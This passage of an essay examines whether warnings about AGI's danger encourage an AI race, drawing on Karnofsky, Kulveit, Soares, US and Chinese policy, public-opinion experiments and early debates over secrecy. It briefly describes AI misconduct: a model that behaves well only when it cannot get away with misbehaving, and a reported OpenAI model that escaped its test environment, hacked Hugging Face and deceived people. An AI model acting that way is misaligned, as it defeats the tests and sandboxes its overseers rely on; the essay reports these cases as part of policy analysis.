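Both models begin with a race already under way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, also considered the harm that talk of a race could do by itself. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict, and looked for ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage cooperation instead.

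President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reported that this view had become commonplace in the world's capitals. The quoted remark is about AI's power and not its danger, though there is no sign that Putin got the idea from anyone's warning.

Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives an example of the harm. The American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there remarked that the plan opened by announcing a race for global dominance, and that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but race talk could plausibly in this way weaken the people who might have restrained a rival country.

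The harm would be greater if China had not been racing to begin with. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would need to do. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Both accounts draw on work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they are not fully independent. A secret programme might leave little public evidence, and the heads of several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI.

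American talk of an AI race could persuade China to start racing even if it isn't already. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a Cambridge collection of essays whose contributors think the accuracy of the arms-race framing matters less than its potential to be self-fulfilling.

### From Aschenbrenner's essay to American policy

Three American documents seem to show a warning about AGI turning into a race to build it. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness". He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He also considered loss of control a serious risk.

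In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, has "Winning the Race" in its title. Aschenbrenner had discussed both the power and the danger of superintelligence, but the commission's recommendation and the plan's title are about getting there first.

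The order of these documents doesn't prove that one led to another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that Aschenbrenner's essay has reportedly been influential in Washington. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also much older. Altman used it in his 2015 email to Musk, and in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

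American fear of Chinese AI did not depend on warnings about AGI either. Transformer traces it to 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used this fear to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on technologies like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

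The Action Plan also has a different goal from Aschenbrenner's. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. The administration sees AI as an international competition but doesn't fully accept the claims about AGI's power. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". The administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed that the first country to build AGI would rule the world.

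The evidence of influence is better for the Biden administration. According to Transformer, senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. People worried about AGI had been discussing all three for years.

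Some of those people also held important posts. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was among the officials whose work led to the October 2022 limits on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy funded two research organisations that advised the government and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder, so the article's writer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's role.

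The US limits on exports to China were mainly a way of slowing it down, which is different from a crash programme to build AGI. They may have gained time for safety work, or they may have convinced Chinese leaders that they were in a race. People worried about AGI probably helped shape what American officials believed, but it is much harder to show that they made the government want to build AGI sooner.

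By September 2026, Trump was hearing from AI companies themselves that AI was dangerous, as Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown. He insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. He had called AI a race since at least 2025, so the warning probably didn't give him the idea, but it didn't change his mind either.

### Whether the same beliefs favour restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* tries to persuade advocates of racing by starting from their own beliefs. If superintelligence would let the United States dominate China, then Chinese leaders should see an American project to build it as a threat to their country's survival. They might attack its data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping the war would stay limited.

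The United States could avoid a Chinese attempt to destroy its project if China didn't understand what superintelligence would do, but then China wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to hurry. It could try to hide the project, but the project's size would make that hard. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't remove the problem, because a country has more reason to destroy a rival's work if it can't steal it.

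The same beliefs make losing control of AGI look worse. A machine that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's army. If it gained that ability in a sudden leap, its builders would have very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related case by changing the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Some of these, such as a preventive war or a dictator's use of AGI, could happen even if researchers learned to make AI do what its owners want. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

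Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, so a country no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back. But a country that valued victory slightly more would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters. They add that a country that develops AI twice as fast has half as long to do safety research with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

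In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues suggest that rival countries share what they learn about safety, which requires less trust than a treaty. Each has a selfish reason to share, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

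These arguments should most affect someone who believes what Aschenbrenner believed. The claim that AGI will be powerful is enough to imply a risk of preventive war, so an official who takes that claim seriously has a reason to be careful even if he thinks rogue machines are science fiction. The arguments do little to persuade officials such as Krishnan, who doubt that AGI is near and want American companies to sell more. They also don't stop the leaders in the first example, who will still build AGI unless something lowers their 20% estimate for China. *The Manhattan Trap* proposes inspections that would let each country check that the other was holding back.

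### The danger claim in Washington and Beijing

Governments have paid some attention to the claim that AGI is dangerous. Members of Congress have proposed letting the US government block dangerous models. Transformer also mentions reports in 2026 that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, so he may want talks for competitive reasons.

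The clearest example is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Earlier that year, he had told Transformer that the party saw AI mainly as a tool for its economic, political and social goals.

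The essay is evidence against the fear that governments hear only the claim about AGI's power, because the party's own journal printed the part of the argument that Karnofsky's friend missed. But the essay is not government policy, and a Chinese general who reads about an intelligence explosion could still draw the same conclusion as the defence minister who wanted to get AGI first. If Chinese leaders drew that conclusion, the government would probably start concentrating the country's advanced chips in a single project, which would be hard to hide from American intelligence.

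## Which messages carry the danger and which carry only the power

What a general or a minister concludes from a warning about AGI depends partly on its content. In the 2023 post that tells the story of the friend, Karnofsky also distinguished messages about AI that he thought were risky to spread on their own from those he wanted many more people to understand.

The simplest risky message is that AI will be a huge deal, perhaps soon. It raises listeners' estimate of what they could gain from AI without raising their estimate of the danger. Karnofsky had spread this message himself, in a series of essays arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history.

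Karnofsky also worried about people who say that AI is dangerous without explaining how. "Dangerous" tends to imply "powerful", and the listener has to guess where the danger comes from. A defence minister will probably guess that it comes from an enemy who gets AI first, which gives her another reason to build it. Karnofsky also thought that someone who has heard only about the obvious risks may decide, once engineers seem to have fixed them, that it is time to develop AI as fast as possible.

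Karnofsky preferred the message that AI could harm the people who build it. In the incentive model, this message makes a listener think disaster is more likely from his own project as well as from his rival's. Films have made the idea familiar but also easy to laugh at, so Karnofsky wanted people to explain how a machine could come to have dangerous aims.

A confident builder can accept all this and still think he would notice a problem in time. Karnofsky therefore wanted people to know that tests can mislead, because an AI might behave well only when it can't get away with misbehaving. This warning also weakens the case for building for a sceptic whose only reason to build AGI is to forestall a more dangerous rival. If he stops trusting his tests and raises his estimate of the chance that his own AGI causes a disaster from 30% to more than about 52%, the extra safety is no longer enough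 to justify building, so he doesn't.

Karnofsky also wanted people to hear that developers should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it. This message is more about developers' duties than about the systems themselves. Such a requirement would make building AGI more expensive, and a listener who expects it to apply to his rivals too has less reason to fear that they will build AGI first.

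Karnofsky sorted the messages using his judgement and experience, not tests. His approach is also hard work for the speaker, because he wanted listeners to understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he preferred repeated conversations to viral posts. One reader complained that the post relied on five or ten others to explain its ideas, and a minister with ten minutes to spare is unlikely to read them.

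### One warning in three versions

Suppose a researcher has time for only a few sentences and can choose between three versions of the same warning.

The power-only version is: "Within ten years, a company may build an AI that can outthink every scientist and general alive."

The vague version adds: "It could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons."

The builder version instead adds, "Nobody knows how to make such a machine obey its owners. It could pass every safety test and then turn on them, and their own country would be no safer than any other."

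The table gives plausible conclusions for three listeners.

| Version | Minister | Investor | Voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power only | We must have it before our rivals do | Somebody will make a fortune, and I want a share | I could lose my job |
| Vague danger | We need our own, as a deterrent | Governments will pay for it, but they may also regulate it | Somebody should keep this under control |
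| Danger to the builder | Getting it first might not protect us, so would our rivals hold back too? | The company I fund could cause the disaster | Nobody should build this until they can show it is safe |

Researchers who compare AGI to nuclear weapons mean to frighten people, but ministers know that countries built nuclear weapons because the weapons were frightening. Similarly, according to Transformer, American officials who accepted the claims about AGI's power concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from reaching AGI first.

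The builder version should make the minister hesitate, unless she is certain that a rival will go ahead anyway. It may even attract investors like Tallinn, who backed DeepMind hoping to make the company more careful.

Voters have little to gain from being first to build AGI, so the danger may matter more to them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that an AI researcher may mention a 10% chance of doom to express great uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. People outside the AI companies increasingly hear such figures as a safety warning.

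### How bluntly to state the danger

Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI safety researcher, was less confident that a better explanation would solve the problem. In 2023 he wrote that the ideas of AGI doom and of a race to AGI have "to some extent, a symbiotic relationship", because each makes the other more believable. News of a race makes doom easier to imagine, and he thought ChatGPT had probably spread more worry than all earlier campaigning about AI safety. Fear of doom can also feed the race, since a person who believes that AGI is coming and fears it may feel that he should be in front because he would be careful. Kulveit thought that Musk's fears, by leading to OpenAI, had probably done more to advance AGI than all the enthusiasts' advocacy up to that point.

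If Kulveit is right, even a warning that AGI might turn on its makers can backfire, since Musk knew of that danger. But he presented this as one perspective among several. Another reader doubted the conclusion, arguing that warnings might at first draw more people into building AI but would draw many more into safety work and campaigns to slow down, and that the resulting laws could delay AGI. The objection is reasonable if everyone the warnings persuade has equal influence, but weaker if one of them has Musk's money.

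Kulveit went on giving interviews, mostly in Czech, where he thought a misunderstanding was unlikely to spread far. He preferred talking about humanity losing control of its future to telling people that their children would die. He borrowed a colleague's comparison of humanity to a herd of cows whose fate the farmer decides. This comparison gives a minister little reason to hurry to build AGI, because it puts the people who build it in the herd with everybody else.

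Nate Soares drew nearly the opposite lesson about tone. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In 2025, shortly before the book came out, he argued that people who fear extinction should say so plainly instead of voicing a milder worry they think will sound more respectable.

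He described a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years.

Soares thought the remark about Iran was timid. It also conveys AI's power without the danger to whoever builds it, because it describes AI as a weapon in an enemy's hands. An official who had heard only that remark would have had a good reason to want better AI than Iran's. The title of Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is just as short but harder to misuse, since "anyone" includes careful companies and friendly countries.

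Soares's best evidence comes from national security professionals, the kind of listener Karnofsky feared most. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven of them for comments on the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. The response was surprisingly good, but Soares was promoting the book, and people can praise a book's seriousness and still want their own country to build AGI.

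His other examples are harder to interpret. SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, asked companies for little more than annual safety reports. Soares had wanted it to address extinction openly. He believed that politicians saw it as regulation of an ordinary industry because it was so mild, and he pointed to Senator Ted Cruz's complaint that regulation would put America behind China. A friend who had helped draft the bill thought instead that it was slightly too controversial. Soares admitted that the evidence fitted both views.

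Vice President Vance's case is more troubling. He had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a race with China can end with AI killing nearly everyone. When an interviewer asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance was set on a suicidal race, while Soares was encouraged that he was discussing the real issue. Both could be right, since the incentive model predicts Vance's answer from someone who understands the danger but expects his rival to keep going.

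Bluntness also suits some speakers better than others. One reader who put the risk closer to 25% than 90% replied that he couldn't honestly just tell people to stop AI, because he thought a badly designed halt could make things much worse.

### What warnings do to people's beliefs

Researchers have tested warnings mostly on the public, and mostly to see whether people believe them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain taking part in three online studies in 2024. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines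 in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ more in content than in tone.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons.

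Researchers tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing and found no consistent sign that it does. Present harms remained the bigger worry. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not settle how such talk affects institutions, funding and regulators' attention, which matter more for an attention hazard than the average person's worries do.

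The ratings also don't separate the power claim from the danger claim. A person who decides that AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe may have become more frightened of it, more impressed by it, or both. In their second study, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately how powerful AI seemed and which policies people supported, but their article focuses on the ratings of risks and benefits.

Longer exposure to a warning might affect people more than a few headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, reports a survey of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment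 was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

These people had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group. Someone can also agree that preventing extinction from AI is a global priority and still build AGI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement calling this a global priority in May 2023, and their companies kept working on AGI.

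### What people want done about AI

People can believe a warning without acting on it. Existential risk came last in the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which asked Americans what would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 questions, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn from a set of 18 on six themes.

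This method only ranks messages against each other, so the existential ones may still have influenced some people. The survey had no question about when participants wanted AI to arrive. The results suggest that some listeners are drawn to security threats in particular, since the messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

An experiment with 1,200 Americans measured how fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about catastrophic AI risk affected support for policies, compared with a control. All three messages increased support for regulating AI. The hopeful message raised it most, partly because it also made people think regulation would work, while the fearful message most clearly raised support for a six-month pause. If fear of AI usually made people want to race, the fearful message should have lowered support for a pause.

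A small pilot in *Effective AI Outreach* supports the same conclusion. People spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80% then reported becoming more supportive of federal regulation. This is weak evidence, because people who have just read a persuasive text can easily guess which answer its author would like.

In the GovAI experiment on an arms race with China, where Musk's warning about war reduced support for military AI, many participants favored both competition and caution. Of those who wanted America to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted it to invest more in military AI. Among the 2,000 participants, the correlation between the two answers was −0.06 in the control group and −0.12 among people who had read Musk's warning, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two views were perfect opposites. Even the control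 group had read that an arms race was beginning, however, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of race talk.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that an actual incident persuades people better than an expert's warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

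Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. But unlike the executives' warnings, the story shows an AI getting away from the company that made it, so a listener doesn't have to take it on trust that AI endangers its builder.

Some of the conservative men then worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Karnofsky's friend went off to build AI at this point in the reasoning, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

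The power claim on its own has had less testing. Engagious also tried out an optimistic script promising great advances in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of its claims. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at least six out of ten. People who said they knew AI applications well rated it higher, even after RAND controlled for sex, age and education, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND suggests that they care more about America seizing an opportunity than about beating a rival.

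That fits the idea that people who see AI's power want their own side to have it. But it is only a correlation, and people who already like technology may both use AI more and want their country to excel at it. Views also differ by party. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

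People who want their country to lead in AI don't necessarily want it to hurry. Most voters in the Change Research survey preferred stricter rules to keeping the lead over China. A politician could therefore justify a race with one accurate poll and a slowdown with another.

### Evidence about the people who decide

An attention hazard depends mainly on a few founders, funders and senior officials, and none of these surveys samples them. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) comes closest, with an experiment on state legislators. In late 2021, the researchers and a think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story about AI, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert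 information about AI, and a control email described only the think tank.

Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control, and expert information did about as well. In both parties, emails about economic and geopolitical matters attracted no more interest than emails about social and ethical ones. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that politicians don't respond only to talk of competition.

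However, Schiff and Schiff measured whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar, not what they concluded. A legislator who wanted to ban AI and one who wanted to subsidise it would both have counted as engaged. State legislators also don't run armies or AI companies, and none of the emails was a warning about AGI.

The pilot study *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for LessWrong readers and asked about half of them to first imagine being an American president who learns that China has made a breakthrough in AI. That group then put the chance of a mutual pause at 19% on average, compared with 13% in the other group. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. The participants were also predicting what governments would do, not deciding what they would do themselves, and LessWrong readers know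 the arguments about danger far better than most presidents.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested decisions rather than opinions. Pairs of people recruited online raced to develop a technology, each choosing between safe and unsafe work in every round. They could see each other's progress, and each player's maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices.

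The game suggests that a minister's reaction to the builder version may depend on where she thinks her country stands. If she believes it is losing, she may accept a danger that would stop her if she thought it was ahead. One important difference from AGI is that a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it. The game also started with both players already racing, so it can't show whether a warning would have kept them out.

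## The case for silence and its costs

Someone who fears that even a careful warning will reach the wrong listener can stay silent, but until 2022 the groups that first worried about AGI mostly talked openly about how powerful and dangerous it would be. They were guarded mainly about technical work that might help somebody build it and about proposals to slow AI down.

### What the early groups said in public

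While the Singularity Institute was running its Summits, Yudkowsky posted hundreds of essays online and wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book from Oxford University Press. Advertising AGI was probably not the main fear of people at the institute, since they held an annual conference about it.

In May 2011, Karnofsky called Tallinn to ask whether the institute's work was useful, and Amodei joined the call. In the published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed whether the institute should raise awareness or do research. Tallinn thought its most important contribution so far was pointing out the problem. He praised the Summit as a place to spread these ideas and planned to speak at the next one. But when Karnofsky asked which of the two he would rather see, Tallinn answered, "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness." He meant that research into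 making AGI safe would help more, and he didn't suggest that awareness could do harm.

Amodei came closer to that idea. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that the actions people associate with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. But he was complaining that the institute's concepts were too vague to guide anyone, and he didn't mention publicity.

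In the emails that followed, Karnofsky described an AGI that could design superweapons for its owner, and wrote that turning one on a day before anyone else would be "a decisive advantage". The two men then agreed to publish the correspondence, which put a strong version of the claim that AGI would be powerful online in 2011. Karnofsky showed no sign then of the worry he would describe twelve years later.

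The next year, Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute's arguments would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe if people accepted them. He thought the institute encouraged people to build agents, which act on their own, when they could build tools, which only display advice for a person to use, as Google Maps does. His concern was therefore different from an attention hazard.

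Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, proposed a more selective approach in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* in 2012. He suggested talking directly to highly competent people whose work was most relevant to AGI, and named Legg, Josh Tenenbaum and Henry Markram. The institute was also studying scientists who had given up dangerous work or turned to campaigning, to learn what had changed their minds. One was Paul Berg, who joined a voluntary halt to research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

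Muehlhauser's plan would have kept the message away from investors and ministers, but neither he nor his readers gave that as a reason for it. One reader wanted to start with a few sympathetic researchers who could advise on how to persuade the rest. Another preferred to go straight to the public, because companies listen to their customers more than to their competitors. A third asked whether hostile public opinion would just drive AGI research underground, and a fourth feared that the institute would make people concerned about safety look like cranks.

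### Keeping technical work private

By 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, was discussing secrecy explicitly. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of a meeting between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. Karnofsky wanted AGI safety to become a large academic field, like string theory. Muehlhauser said the real disagreement was about whether people could work on most of the problem in public, since somebody could use knowledge of how to build safe AGI to build unsafe AGI.

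Yudkowsky estimated that roughly 10% of the work on a safe AGI concerned what the machine should want, and the other 90% was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing a complete solution would therefore also reveal most of how to build an AGI. He said he would like Karnofsky's plan better if he could imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a safe AGI but nobody had known how to build any AGI five years earlier.

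Yudkowsky's worry is about idea and data hazards, which call for a different kind of silence than an attention hazard does. Someone who shares his worry can tell the whole world that AGI is powerful and deadly, as long as they keep their mathematics private. MIRI did not keep all of its mathematics private. Yudkowsky was trying to describe open problems for others to solve, and had just lectured at MIT.

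One of his remarks does come close to an attention hazard. He doubted that anyone could explain the problem of safe AGI to politicians, but he thought well-known AI researchers might get $100 million if they all made a fuss about needing AI to fend off terrorists. He expected officials to respond to the claim about AI's power and miss the one about its danger. But he was arguing that appeals to government would fail, and he didn't say they would start a race.

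Karnofsky strongly disagreed. He thought it wasn't hard to get powerful people to support caution about a technology with military uses, and that people tend to cooperate once they recognise a technology as dangerous. Amodei added that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. By 2023 Karnofsky was much more worried about listeners in government, so he had apparently changed his mind about how they respond.

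### The near-taboo on slowing AI

In December 2022, Grace wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had usually dismissed slowing it down, and she agreed with another writer that there was a "quasi-taboo" on the topic. Many of the same people were happy to consider building a perfectly good superintelligence, which she thought might well be as hard as slowing AI down.

Grace had spent months collecting reasons for people's reluctance to slow AI. Some thought it was futile, or that only the more careful companies and countries would slow down. Others didn't want to betray AI researchers, who were often their friends and whose goodwill might matter for safety. Some disliked sounding like Luddites, and some associated "slow down AI" with sabotage or terrorism. Grace's list doesn't include the fear that talking about AGI's danger would advertise its power.

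Other worries about reputation applied to any public discussion of extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described several ways such discussion could break down. Repeated false alarms could teach people to ignore it, political parties could take sides on it, and its resemblance to science fiction could stop people from taking it seriously. They also mentioned evidence that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist.

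The table shows what each of these concerns would give people a reason to keep quiet about.

| Concern | What people would avoid | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Attention hazard | Telling new audiences how powerful AGI would be | Karnofsky's 2023 post |
| Idea and data hazards | Publishing technical work that could help build AGI | Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in 2013 |
| Reputation | Predictions that sound alarmist or like science fiction | Critch and Krueger |
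| Friendship with AI researchers | Calls to slow AI down | Grace |
| Futility | Calls to slow AI down | Grace |

The early groups' behaviour fits the second, fourth and fifth rows better than the first. For years they told new audiences about AGI's power. Some of them wanted to protect technical work, and many avoided the subject of slowing AI.

We can't tell from these documents which motive was strongest. Anyone who kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to AGI had good reason not to explain that publicly. One person could also have had several motives for silence, and people may have given Grace the reason that sounded best. She suspected that some of the real motives were less respectable than the stated ones. We can say only that fear of an attention hazard rarely came up in the public discussions of these years, though people discussed other dangers of openness freely.

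### A rule for deciding whether to speak

Whether it was wise to speak so openly is a separate question, which depends on what a listener would do with each of the two claims and whether he would soon have believed them anyway. The rule below is a simple illustration with invented numbers.

Let B be the good done by a new believer in AGI's danger, and H the harm done by a new believer in its power. Among listeners of the same kind, let sd be the share who would soon have believed in the danger without the warning, and sp the share who would soon have believed in the power. If the warning convinces the listener of both claims, its net value per listener is

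(1 − sd)B − (1 − sp)H.

The two shares reduce the effect of the warning because it changes nothing for people who would have reached the same belief without it.

Suppose a wealthy investor in 2010 has never thought about AGI. If B is 1, H is 3 and both shares are 0.1, the net value of warning him is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × 3, or −1.8, so it would be better not to warn him. When the two shares are equal, they change the size of the warning's effect, but whether it does good depends only on whether B is larger than H. If only half of such investors take in the danger, the net value falls to −2.25.

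Both quantities vary greatly with the audience. A mathematics student has no money to put into AGI but might spend a career making it safe. A voter can do little in either direction. A researcher already trying to build AGI could do great harm, but the warning doesn't add to it because he already believes in AGI's power.

| Listener | B | H | sd | sp | Net value of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
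| Investor new to AGI | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Mathematics student | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
| Voter | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Researcher already building AGI | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The last row supports Muehlhauser's plan to approach AGI researchers, although he didn't argue for it in this way. But Legg, one of the three people he named, was a poor choice because he had already lectured on the dangers of superintelligence before he helped found DeepMind. Both shares were close to 1 for him, so a warning would have made almost no difference.

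A few listeners can decide whether a public event does good. If two investors and 98 voters attend a talk, its total value is 0.81. Replacing one voter with a third investor lowers the total to about −1.0. By this rule, the Summits had a risky audience because they brought together founders and investors. But replacing ten voters with mathematics students would add about 13 to the total, and the Summits may have had many such students in the audience.

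The rule depends on guesses about B and H, which nobody has measured. It also treats each listener as typical of a group, when one unusual person can matter more than thousands of others. And the same person can do both good and harm. Yudkowsky's warnings led Tallinn to support safety research, but also to invest in DeepMind.

### What silence costs

The rule gives silence a value of zero, which is too high, because people who keep quiet about a danger leave everyone else less time to prepare for it. Grace pointed out that delaying AI by a year would give the world eight billion extra person-years, so the delay could be valuable even if people used only a tiny part of that time well. Warning people a year earlier also gives them another year to prepare, without delaying AI.

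Some people thought the public and politicians wouldn't understand a warning, in which case little would be lost by staying silent. Grace doubted this. She had talked about AI risk with strangers, including many Uber drivers, and couldn't remember any trouble. A make-up artist in a shop ranted to her at length about the dangers of advanced AI. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals in social circles close to those of people worried about AI. These are anecdotes, and she was unsure how far they applied outside her own culture. But they suggest that people who assumed the public couldn't follow the argument should have tested that assumption first.

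Silence also protects bad arguments from critics. Karnofsky could object to the Singularity Institute's reasoning in 2012 only because the institute had published it. Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's post and agreed that its complaints were generally either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. A group that kept its reasoning private might have gone years without hearing these complaints.

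Critch and Krueger included this problem among the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. They wrote that if researchers come to see ordinary discussion of extinction from AI as spreading information hazards, joint work on preventing extinction could suffer. Individuals would also lose chances to improve their own judgement by talking to others. They presented this as a possibility and gave no evidence that it had already happened. Karnofsky's decision not to publish his examples of the attention hazard may be a small instance of the problem.

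Secrecy can also serve the people who keep the secret. Bostrom commented that "secrecy breeds corruption" and noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who said that government officials who gain status from access to secrets will naturally think that publishing them is dangerous. Kantrowitz believed that openness in peacetime would even make a country stronger militarily.

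This applies awkwardly to the people worried about AGI. Some had invested in AI companies or worked for them, and many had friends who did. Silence about slowing AI suited those companies well. People may have kept quiet for honest reasons, but an outsider could not have told.

If people worried about AGI say nothing, the enthusiasts will still talk about it. Kurzweil was already predicting superhuman AI in popular books, and Goertzel was telling audiences that AGI could cure diseases. An investor who heard only from them would learn that AGI was powerful but hear much less about why it might be dangerous. Bostrom suggested that when partial information causes harm, the best response may be to provide more information. This investor is a good example, because he already believes that AGI is powerful, which is the half of the argument that could do harm.

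Finally, if people learn that experts privately expected a catastrophe but said little in public, they may not trust the experts' next warning, or their reassurances. Bostrom thought the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness might be that convenient exceptions could weaken the fragile norm of truthfulness. Not raising a subject is different from lying about it, and most people accept that a doctor or a diplomat may be discreet. But a journalist or an official will eventually ask a quiet expert about AGI directly, and the expert will then have to choose between answering honestly and staying silent.

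### The unilateralist's curse

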